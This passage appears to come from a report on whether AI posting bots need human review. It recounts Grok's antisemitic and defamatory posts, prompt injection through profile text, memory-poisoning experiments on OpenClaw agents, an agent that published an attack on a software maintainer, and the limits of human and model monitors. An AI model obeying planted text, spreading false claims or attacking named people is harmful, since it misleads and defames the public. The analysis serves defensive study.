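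The model also can't reliably separate text it should read from instructions it should follow. Both reach it in the same stretch of text. The bot's software usually adds markers that show where each part came from, and developers train models to put the operator's instructions first. But this training only makes the right behavior more likely, so a stranger's post that is worded like an instruction can still change what the model writes. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, an account of an attack on Grok users' private data, describes the root cause as unsolved and says developers can only steer models away from particular harmful actions.

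Bad material gets into a bot's posts in four main ways:

- The model imitates the tone of the thread it is replying to.
- The model obeys planted text, meaning words that an outsider has put where the bot will read them in order to change what it posts.
- The bot saves something false or hostile in its memory and uses it later.
- Someone on the operator's own staff changes the standing instructions.

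Outsiders can influence a bot's tone, plant text for it to read, or put false information in its memory without access to its software. Grok's public failures involved tone, planted text and changes made by staff. The worst combined a staff change with imitation of the posts around it.

### Staff changes at xAI

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and had it show its reasoning. According to Czopek, Grok cited an instruction to ignore any source saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee for pushing the change without approval. One person had been able to alter what Grok told everybody on X. Babuschkin said that the employee had meant to help and that xAI reversed the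 change as soon as users pointed it out.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. The phrase refers to the false claim that South Africa organizes the killing of white farmers. When one user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok wrote about attacks on farms and never mentioned baseball. In mid-May, Grok also said in a reply that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews.

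On 15 May, xAI blamed the South Africa replies on an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, which had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The Intercept (2025) points out that xAI did not explain who made the change or how. Grok had written in replies to users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. A bot's account of its own behavior is usually weak evidence, but a model can copy an instruction in its context, and xAI's statement supports at least part of what Grok wrote.

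Users noticed this change quickly because the replies had nothing to do with the questions. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have mistaken the replies for Grok's usual answers. The February change was closer to that, since it affected answers to one narrow question, and users found it because they could read Grok's reasoning.

xAI promised three safeguards after the May failure. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team to respond to bad answers at any hour. Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again.

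### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that runs before Grok writes a reply. xAI later said the update had accidentally restored instructions that the company had retired (reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The instructions told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" in an engaging way.

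The best-known posts of the next day were about a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok wrongly identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths. It then wrote "Every damn time" about the surname. Antisemites use this phrase to blame Jews for whatever they are complaining about. When users asked what it meant, Grok wrote that people with such surnames kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism". One user asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. In another reply, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

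CBS News reports that users told Grok it had misidentified the woman, and that Grok admitted the error several times. It still kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. This makes sense if the model was continuing the whole thread, because an admission adds a sentence or two to the context and leaves all the earlier posts in place.

xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot, which puts the pause at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. So Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong. xAI has not said whether the monitoring team it had promised in May raised the alarm. Its first public statement thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly.

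To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system one at a time to see whether the fault disappeared. It concluded that the lines about bluntness, matching tone and being engaging had led Grok to set aside its core values to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. Grok followed the tone of earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Ablations are better evidence than a guess, but xAI's statement doesn't include their results, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed.

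Two of the three lines look harmless. An operator who wanted a friendly bot might well tell it to match the tone of a conversation and sound human. Those instructions produce a chatty reply in a thread about tomatoes, but when people in a thread are insulting a neighbor, they amount to telling the bot to join in. Tests on polite threads would not reveal this.

Grok's replies to extremists fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that Grok echoed the rhetoric of far-right figures when replying to their posts, including those of Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab.

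### Whether users provoked Grok

In a shorter explanation on 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated. This fits Grok's answer about a 20th-century figure, since the wording of the question encouraged that answer. It also partly fits xAI's fuller account, since the restored instructions would have made Grok more compliant. But Musk emphasised what users did, while xAI emphasised an update the company had made itself.

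The main objection to Musk's claim that users manipulated Grok is that, according to Engadget, it sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting. A user who asks a bot to identify a woman in a picture, for example, has not asked about Jewish surnames. Manipulation is a poor explanation for such replies because it requires someone to be trying to manipulate the bot. Imitation can explain some of them, because hostile posts in a thread can affect the bot's tone even when the user's question is neutral.

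Neither version explains what Grok posted before the update. Two days earlier, on 5 July, it wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Axios also cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who said that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was nothing new. The count is weak evidence, because people use the phrase about all sorts of things and Reichlin-Melnick didn't say how many of Grok's uses referred to surnames. The Hollywood post is stronger evidence because it has a date and a plain meaning. It appeared the day after Musk announced the improved Grok, so the instructions xAI deliberately added may have contributed to it. The accidental update probably explains why 8 July was so much worse than the days before, but not everything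 Grok wrote that week.

Some people blame the training data instead. Axios points out that Musk trained Grok on posts from X after loosening the site's rules on extremist speech, and argues that the bot reflects the site. This may explain why Grok could use an antisemitic meme so fluently, but not the sudden change, which xAI traced to the instructions rather than the model. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* rejects both Musk's explanation and the idea that Grok simply mirrors the internet. A model's training and its context both affect what it writes. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

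xAI removed the old code, said it had rebuilt the system "to prevent further abuse", and published new instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes several of them. Grok may now ignore a user who demands a partisan answer to a political question. The new instructions still tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided that it has solid empirical evidence for them. xAI therefore seems to have treated imitation as the main fault and political incorrectness as acceptable within limits. The model has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, which it does badly when its search results are full of propaganda. The Decoder calls xAI's explanation flimsy because Musk had openly set out to make Grok a political counterweight to other chatbots.

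The May safeguards did little to prevent any of this. Publishing the instructions informs outsiders only if the published file matches what the model receives. In July the harmful lines arrived through a code update, so someone who checked the file on GitHub might not have seen them. Requiring employees to get approval before editing the instructions also fails if an engineer can change them by editing something else. Even after the repair, Grok 4 found the name "MechaHitler" online when users asked for its surname.

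### Planted text, from Tay to August 2026

People provoked bots long before Grok. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users baited it into offensive posts within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down and apologized, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

In August 2026, X users discovered that they could get Grok to repeat text from their own profiles. Grok then posted, under its own name, a baseless accusation that Elon Musk viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the posts spread widely.

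Grok failed in this way without any change to its instructions or a hostile thread to imitate. The abusive words were in the profile, so the request to Grok could look harmless by itself. Checking only the request would have revealed nothing wrong, but checking the finished reply could have caught both the accusation and the threat. Bots read text from many places besides the post they are answering, including display names, linked pages and pictures, and strangers control all of them.

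When users asked Grok to explain itself, it blamed "prompt injection" and said its accusation against Elon Musk was a system error with no evidence behind it, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). This explanation matches what journalists reported, but it came from the bot, so it can't replace a statement from xAI about which part of the system failed.

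Musk owns the company that runs Grok, and his accusers had made their trick obvious by targeting him. A private person would be in a worse position, because a screenshot of the reply could leave out the profile text and the request to repeat it. Readers would then see a sincere-sounding claim about that person, with no sign that a stranger had written it.

### False claims that stay in memory

A bot with a memory can also pick up something false and use it days later. OpenClaw agents are particularly exposed because, by default, their timed runs share a session with the owner's conversations. Whatever an agent reads on Moltbook at night, unseen by the owner, is therefore still in its context when the owner asks a question in the morning.

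In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far false claims could travel by this route. They built a private copy of Moltbook from the site's open-source code, so that no real agents would read their false posts. They set up five OpenClaw agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents differed only in their persona files, which made them bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical.

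The false posts covered nine scenarios. Three recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted invented financial products with a hidden weakness, and three cited academic papers that did not exist. None of the posts contained an instruction to the agent, so a filter for hidden commands would have found nothing. After an agent read a post during a timed run, its owner asked it a question on the subject. A second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the post had misled the agent, for example into recommending the unsafe version without mentioning the risk.

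In the first experiment, the owner's question came straight after the timed run. When a moderator had apparently written the false post and every comment agreed with it, the bold agent was misled 61% of the time and the skeptical one 17% of the time. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status. This is a problem for operators because an attacker can't easily become a moderator but can register several accounts and have them agree with each other. Web search helped little, partly because agents were free not to use it. It left the bold agent's rate unchanged and reduced the skeptical agent's to 11%.

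In the second experiment, the owner chatted with the agent, in most cases asked it to save its notes, and then ended the session. The question came in a new session, where the agent had only its saved notes to draw on. A third experiment repeated this with the false post hidden among 19 harmless ones.

| Owner's request before the session ended | Saved, false post alone | Misled later, false post alone | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
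|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

These figures are for agents without web search. With it, the rates in the bottom row fell from 75.6% to 42.2% and from 17.8% to 11.1%.

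The problem is much smaller in the columns for one post in 20, which are closer to ordinary browsing. The percentages are consistent with one run for each of the 45 combinations of five agents and nine scenarios, so 17.8% would be eight runs. With so few runs, the dip in the fourth row could easily be chance.

No false claims survived in the experiment when the owner didn't ask the bot to save anything. But avoiding such requests may not be a sufficient defense, because Zhang and colleagues explain that OpenClaw can also save material without being asked. Depending on its settings, when a session grows too long, a model chooses what to keep before the program shortens the record. The experiment doesn't show how often false claims would survive that step.

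The study measured the advice an agent gave its owner, not its public posts. It used one small model and the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. OpenClaw later began removing scheduled runs in which nothing notable happened from its record. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main weakness remains, because the agent still reads strangers' posts in the same session where it answers its owner.

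If a posting bot saves a false claim in its notes, the claim would be in its context when it consults those notes before writing. The bot could then publish the claim as fact, because saved notes often leave out where a claim came from. An operator who searched that day's threads for the source might find nothing, since the bot could have read the claim a week earlier. Other agents could then read the post and save the claim themselves, although nobody has yet measured whether false claims spread between agents this way.

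An operator who gives a bot a cheerful or bold character to make it more entertaining may also make it easier to mislead. In the first experiment, the cheerful agent was misled 58% of the time, more than three times as often as the skeptical one.

### Risky instructions on Moltbook

On the real Moltbook, agents also read a lot of advice from other agents. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for keywords that might lead another agent to act, such as "run", "execute", "need to" and "steps". They found at least one keyword in 7,173 posts (18.4%).

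This is a count of posts that contain directive words, and most of them may be harmless. It includes both "You should read this poem" and an instruction to delete a folder. It might not include a dangerous suggestion phrased as a personal story, such as an agent's happy account of switching off its safety checks. Manik and Wang also had no record of whether any agent followed the advice.

Manik and Wang sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Most were neutral or didn't fit a category. Comments that warned or discouraged, with words such as "unsafe" or "risky", made up a larger share of replies to posts with directive language than to other posts. Insults were rare on both kinds of post. Manik and Wang see this as an early sign that agents regulate each other without human moderators.

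Some agents probably pushed back against bad advice, but the keyword search can't distinguish pushback from agreement about a danger. If one agent writes "You should change your passwords" and another answers that old passwords are unsafe, the search would count the answer as a warning against the post. Posts with technical instructions also attract more talk of safety than posts about consciousness, whatever the commenters think of the advice.

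Even so, agents in the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues were misled much less often when at least one comment cast doubt on the false post, even if the post appeared to come from a moderator. A single skeptical reply might therefore protect many of the agents that read the thread later. Most threads in Manik and Wang's data had no such reply, since there were only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, which means at least 85% of the posts had no recorded comment.

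## Whether posts need review before publication

The argument for pre-publication review has four premises:

1. A language model writes a harmful post at some rate above zero.
2. A bot that posts enough will eventually publish one.
3. Nobody can fully recall a public post.
4. A person who read the drafts would catch most of the harmful ones.

If all four conditions hold, review prevents some harm that deletion can't undo. It still may not be worth the trouble, because it takes time and delays harmless posts too.

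### The arithmetic of rare failures

If each post has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful post among n posts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if a bot makes 400 posts a week and p is 1 in 1,000 (both figures are illustrative), it has a 33% chance of publishing at least one harmful post in any given week. Over a year, about 21 of its 20,800 posts would be harmful.

A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful drafts cuts the chance of a harmful post being published in a given week to about 4%, but about two still get through each year. Reading the drafts at 15 seconds each takes about 87 hours a year, or between four and five hours for each harmful post stopped.

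The risk depends heavily on how often the bot posts. With the same probability p that any one post is harmful, a bot that posts once a week has only a 5% chance of publishing anything harmful in a year.

### Rates for real bots

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 conversations involving Grok on X from March to early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, which is close to the 1 in 1,000 in the example.

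This rate is a rough guide to harm. Some flagged replies were only what a user had requested, such as a translation of a post about floods in Nepal with added swearing. The classifier detects abusive language, so it would miss a politely worded false accusation. Migliarini and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. They also gathered only about 150 conversations per six-hour period in July, so their sample would include at most about 400 from Grok's 16-hour failure that month.

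Rates on Moltbook are much higher. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labeled 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were in a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs says may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.48% of all posts. At that rate, an agent that posts 400 times a week would publish about six malicious posts a week. However, few agents are likely to match the average, because ten accounts produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious content in data from Zerhoudi and colleagues.

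Small tests often miss rare failures, so a bot that seems well behaved may still fail often enough to matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a model may give a harmful answer to a request it nearly always refuses if someone repeats the request often enough. They give each request its own chance of failure, p_i, so the chance of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Much of the total risk often comes from the few requests with the highest p_i.

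Jones and colleagues estimated how the highest risks grow as the number of requests increases. When they used 900 test requests to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a serious danger, but a tenfold error would turn 21 harmful posts a year into 2 or 210.

### When failures come in clusters

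The simple formula treats each post as a separate roll of the dice, but many failures share a cause, such as one bad instruction.

Suppose the bot that posts 400 times a week never fails at random, but once a year a faulty update makes all its posts harmful. It writes about 2.4 posts an hour, so if the operator takes nine hours to stop it, it publishes about 21 harmful posts, the same yearly total as before. The chance of harmful posts in a given week is now about 2%, but they come all at once, and their number depends on how quickly the operator stops the bot. An operator who acts within an hour limits them to two or three. A fault that lasted 16 hours, as Grok's did, would produce 38 harmful posts, and one that lasted six days, as long as MJ Rathbun kept running, would produce 343.

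Even a poor reviewer helps with this kind of failure. Someone who recognizes one bad draft in seven would, on average, notice the problem at the seventh draft. This assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of catching the problem in each draft, which is doubtful, since a person who misses it in the first may also miss it in the next six.

Reading a sample of published posts can also reveal a cluster of bad ones. An operator who reads one in ten posts as they appear has an 89% chance of seeing at least one of 21 bad posts. The clustering of bad posts is therefore a better reason to watch a bot closely than to read every draft.

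The operator can't count on readers to object to unsafe posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the ten Moltbook accounts with the most unsafe content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Some bursts of posts are also too fast for any person to stop. 10a Labs found spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute.

### Whether deletion is enough

Deleting a bad post quickly may prevent most of the harm if hardly anyone has seen it. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of comments on Moltbook received any reply.

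These figures describe ordinary posts, and a harmful post may get far more attention. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in the data of Migliarini and colleagues, while the median in the other study was zero. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that a few replies get most of the attention. An outrageous reply is more likely to be one of them, and people will take screenshots of it. A post with few readers can also do harm if one of them is, for example, the employer of someone it accuses.

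Public corrections are no substitute for deletion. Community Notes usually take hours to appear. Bobek and colleagues studied the notes volunteers wrote on posts that users had asked Grok about, and found that only 18.8% were ever rated helpful enough to be shown. Deletion is enough for many bad posts but not for the few that spread.

### How well people review machine output

The reviewer's 90% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. People are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

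Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software and ask the user's permission before risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A high approval rate proves neither carelessness nor trust. A perfect reviewer of the example bot would approve 99.9% of its posts, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

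Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, roughly the number of posts the example bot makes in a day.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so an operator with a reputation at stake might do better. Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those who judged each action separately approved 40% of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. In the first group of 94 participants, the 16 who instead wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of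 this overreach.

Reviewers can read a post more easily than a computer command, but they may still miss errors in it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate checkers made no difference, but people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Reviewers of bot posts will probably also catch slurs more reliably than plausible false dates.

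After the first three tables, these checkers spent an average of 48 seconds on each table. At that pace, reviewing the example bot's posts would take 277 hours a year instead of 87.

People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because the typical student was wrong more often than right about the images that showed one.

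An operator could instead hold a post if any reviewer objects. Three reviewers as good as these students would then stop 87% of harmful posts if their mistakes were independent, but when harmful posts are rare, all reviewers become more likely to miss them. If 1 in 1,000 posts were harmful, they would be a hundred times rarer than the cancerous cells, and a reviewer would see one about every two and a half weeks. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, participants missed positives less often when the organizers mixed in more positive examples with known answers. An operator could likewise mix known bad drafts into the posts under review.

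Some faults aren't visible in a draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal drafting, points out that a text doesn't show what it leaves out, so a reviewer has to redo the work to find the gap. For example, a reviewer who read only MJ Rathbun's attack could not have learned that the agent's first attempt at the code had failed the project's tests.

The evidence about experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, the participants were experts doing tasks that matched their work. A local editor who reviews a local news bot's posts may therefore do much better than a paid stranger.

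The table applies several of these catch rates to the example bot. The rates come from other tasks, so the results show only how much depends on the reviewer.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a harmful post in a week | Harmful posts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No review | 33% | 21 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 29% | 18 |
| 31% | Beck and colleagues, errors about rules | 24% | 14 |
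| 48.9% | Epping and colleagues, rare cells | 18% | 11 |
| 82% | Beck and colleagues, swapped digits and similar errors | 7% | 4 |
| 90% | Assumed in the example | 4% | 2 |

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic tested its automatic check, which uses a second model, on the same dangerous commands. The check blocked 89.0% of them, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. It stopped 800 commands that the human testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

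The check did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocking 0.4% of ordinary actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

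That check decides whether a user authorized a command. A model that reviews posts has to decide whether a claim is true and fair, which may be harder. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with humans at judging whether videos were suitable for advertisers, and found that the models were cheaper but the humans were more accurate, particularly in nuanced cases. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), AI systems searched ten research papers for 100 inserted errors. All the systems struggled with omissions, and seven of the errors were not found by any system.

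An operator can also have a model screen every post and a person review only the ones it holds. With the 17% and 0.4% error rates from Anthropic's earlier test, the model would hold about 100 of the example bot's posts a year, 17 of them harmful, and let three or four harmful ones through. The person would read about 100 posts a year instead of 20,800. About one in six would be harmful, so the rarity of harmful posts would be much less of a problem for the reviewer.

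*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this approach with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending only some, though the study did not test real reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a similar system, in which a model ranked tweets so that moderators read the riskiest first. It concluded that this system could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets and would cost less than the maximum fines regulators can impose.

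### The case against review

Review makes live conversation nearly impossible. Grok usually answers within minutes, and nobody could check facts that fast around the clock.

A delay matters less for fact-checking requests than for casual chat. Bobek and colleagues found that users who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of six hours after the post appeared, so another ten minutes would make little difference. Requests for casual chat came after about seven minutes, and waiting ten minutes for each reply would spoil the conversation.

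The cost of review is a problem mainly when the reviewer has to check facts. Renault and colleagues studied 1.67 million fact-check requests made over eight months. Reading the replies at 15 seconds each would take about 7,000 hours, and five full-time employees could have done that in the same period. Ten minutes per reply is more realistic for checking a claim, and would have required about 200 employees.

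For some bots, review would prevent too little harm to justify the work. A bot that invents names for imaginary cheeses, for example, makes no sincere-sounding claims that could mislead anyone. But a bot with an absurd purpose can still be unsafe. Yannic Kilcher called GPT-4chan a prank, and if a joke bot takes requests, anyone can ask it for a joke about a named classmate.

Review can also become a formality. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. The user had approved everything automatically in 80 of these, and the request was too unclear to judge in 31, with some overlap.

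When review is a formality, a company can still blame the employee who clicked "approve". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that responsibility can be attributed only if the system's behavior can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. An employee who has two seconds to review each post does not meet that condition.

This objection applies to bad review, and operators can check whether theirs is bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's work, and testing whether they notice errors inserted on purpose. The last test is the most informative for a posting bot, because even a careful reviewer will reject very little when harmful posts are rare.

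### Which bots need review

Reading every draft makes the most sense for a bot that posts a few times a day about news, health, money or real people, especially under a name that readers trust. A newspaper's headline bot is one example. Reading ten posts a day at 48 seconds each takes eight minutes, and nobody is waiting for a reply. An agent like MJ Rathbun may post more often, but its operator could still read anything it writes about a named person.

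If people had to review every reply before it was posted, a bot like Grok that answers the public all day would no longer be useful as a live service, and tired reviewers would probably miss a lot. Its operator would do better to have a model hold the riskiest replies for a person to review, and to keep someone on duty who can stop the bot immediately. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets his coding agent work without asking permission, but reads each of its reviews of other teams' code before it goes out. A reply bot could similarly explain the offside rule immediately but hold an accusation against a named referee for review.

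Skipping review is easiest to justify for a bot that writes about one harmless subject, takes no requests and doesn't read strangers' posts, like the one that names cheeses. A small audience alone is a weaker reason to skip review, because someone searching for a person's name can find a post that almost nobody saw when it was published.

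## Safeguards operators use

An operator who doesn't read every draft has to rely on other safeguards. Some are instructions in the bot's context, such as "never discuss private people", which a model usually follows. Others are code, such as a script that blocks any post containing a name. Code can act only on what software can detect, but it applies every time, provided the bot can't edit it. An OpenClaw agent running on its owner's computer may well be able to edit it.

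The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, a set of proposed rules for free software projects, includes the rule "Do not publish." Under this rule, the agent saves its text as a draft and a named person sends it. The foundation argues that telling the agent not to post stops it from posting, while telling a person to review posts does not. This overstates what an instruction can do, because the agent may ignore it. If the agent has no access token for the account, it can't post even when it ignores the rule.

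### Before the bot writes

A simple safeguard is to give the bot a narrow subject. Higgins (2016), in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*, describes a Twitter bot he decided not to make. It would have worked through popular songs from around 1900 that the New York Public Library had digitized, but many of them were extremely racist. He found the problem before launch because he could look through his source. Nobody can read all of a language model's training data, so the operator has to instruct the bot to keep to its subject and then check that its drafts do.

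Limiting a bot to a narrow subject rules out most requests for abusive content, but a user can still ask a gardening bot for a story in which a named classmate poisons the neighbors' roses. The limit also doesn't prevent errors within the subject, such as bad advice on weedkiller.

A ban on posts about named private people is relatively easy to automate, because software can look for names in a draft and hold the draft if any of them is not on a list of public figures. This check would have held MJ Rathbun's post attacking Scott Shambaugh. It would miss a post about "the maintainer who closed my pull request", even though anyone with a link to the pull request could identify the maintainer. It would also hold some harmless posts, such as a gardening bot's posts about basil and roses, because Basil and Rose are also people's names.

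Many bot makers of the 2010s also had their bots leave strangers alone. Kazemi (2013), in *Basic Twitter bot etiquette*, gives four rules:

- Don't mention people who haven't opted in.
- Don't follow people who haven't opted in.
- Don't use a hashtag that already exists.
- Stay within the platform's limits on how often software may post.

A bot can handle opt-ins automatically. In Kazemi's example, a user sends the bot the words "mention me" and the bot adds that user to a list. A bot called Robot J McCarthy replied to people who had not opted in. For years it answered tweets that mentioned communism or socialism with put-downs in the style of a 1950s anti-Communist. *Ethical bot-making*, a guide by another bot maker, counts two and a half million of these tweets and says many people felt harassed.

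Opting in protects only the person who calls the bot. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, for example, the woman had not chosen to deal with Grok. Exceptions can also weaken an opt-in rule. For group chats, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* has the agent speak when someone addresses it, but also when a joke fits or when it can correct important misinformation. On a public site, an agent with these exceptions could join any argument in which it thought someone was wrong.

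The persona file affects how much a bad post hurts. Kazemi told the magazine Motherboard that he tried to make his bots seem "as inhuman and alien as possible", because a cruel remark hurts less coming from an obviously simple program (reprinted in Rosenberg, 2016, *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*). This works less well now because language models write so fluently, but an operator can still leave out a human name, a photograph and an invented past.

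An operator can also stop the bot from editing its persona file, for example by making the file read-only for the user account the bot runs under. OpenClaw owners need to lock the operating rules in AGENTS.md too, because the default version has the agent update that file when it learns a lesson. An agent with a locked persona could therefore still rewrite its rules about posting. Wilson and colleagues froze both files. Neither lock covers saved memories, which in Tallam's test preserved much of a changed persona after the original file was restored.

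Finally, the bot's software can put strangers' posts between markers, with a note that they are material to read, not instructions. The two cautious agents in the Columbia study had a rule to ignore instructions embedded in other agents' posts, but the study did not test that rule with planted text. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly could treat a false claim as true if the claim contained no instruction, like the ones Zhang and colleagues used.

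Limiting what a fooled model can do is more reliable. If the program that reads strangers' posts has no access to private files, long-term memory or the account's token, the worst it can produce is a bad draft, which later checks may catch. OpenClaw's template includes a similar rule that the agent loads its long-term memory only in direct chats with its owner. But timed runs share the owner's session by default, so it is unclear whether the rule protects an agent that reads Moltbook on a timer.

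### OpenClaw's rule about asking first

OpenClaw's default rules used to tell agents to ask before posting in public. The April 2026 version that Wilson and colleagues used lists "Sending emails, tweets, public posts" under "Ask first", along with anything else that leaves the owner's machine.

The current template is looser. An agent may do anything its user asked for, including posting on the user's behalf, and must ask only before taking public actions the user did not request.

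Skipping confirmation for posts the owner requested makes sense for an assistant, since an owner who says "post this photo" doesn't want to confirm it again. For a posting bot, it removes most of the protection, because the owner asks once for regular posts and the agent can then treat every later post as requested. Under the current wording, MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh would arguably have counted as requested, since the bot's operator had told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub.

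An owner who wants to see posts before they are published has to add a rule, and the rule should require approval for each post. "Show me the exact text and wait for my answer" is less ambiguous than "ask before posting", which an agent could satisfy by asking only once.

### Word lists

A word list is the oldest and simplest filter. *New npm package for bot-makers* (Kazemi, 2013) introduced one called wordfilter that other programmers could add to their bots. Kazemi's rule of thumb was that his bots shouldn't say anything he wouldn't say himself. The list covers racist, sexist and ableist terms but leaves out ordinary swearing, which he didn't mind.

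The program looks for each listed string anywhere in the post, even inside a longer word. People keep coining slurs by joining words together, and matching fragments catches many of these without updates to the list. Fragment matching also blocks "homogenous" and "Pakistan", which Kazemi accepted. A joke bot can do without those words, but a world news bot with the same filter would silently drop every story about Pakistan, so its operator would need a list of exceptions.

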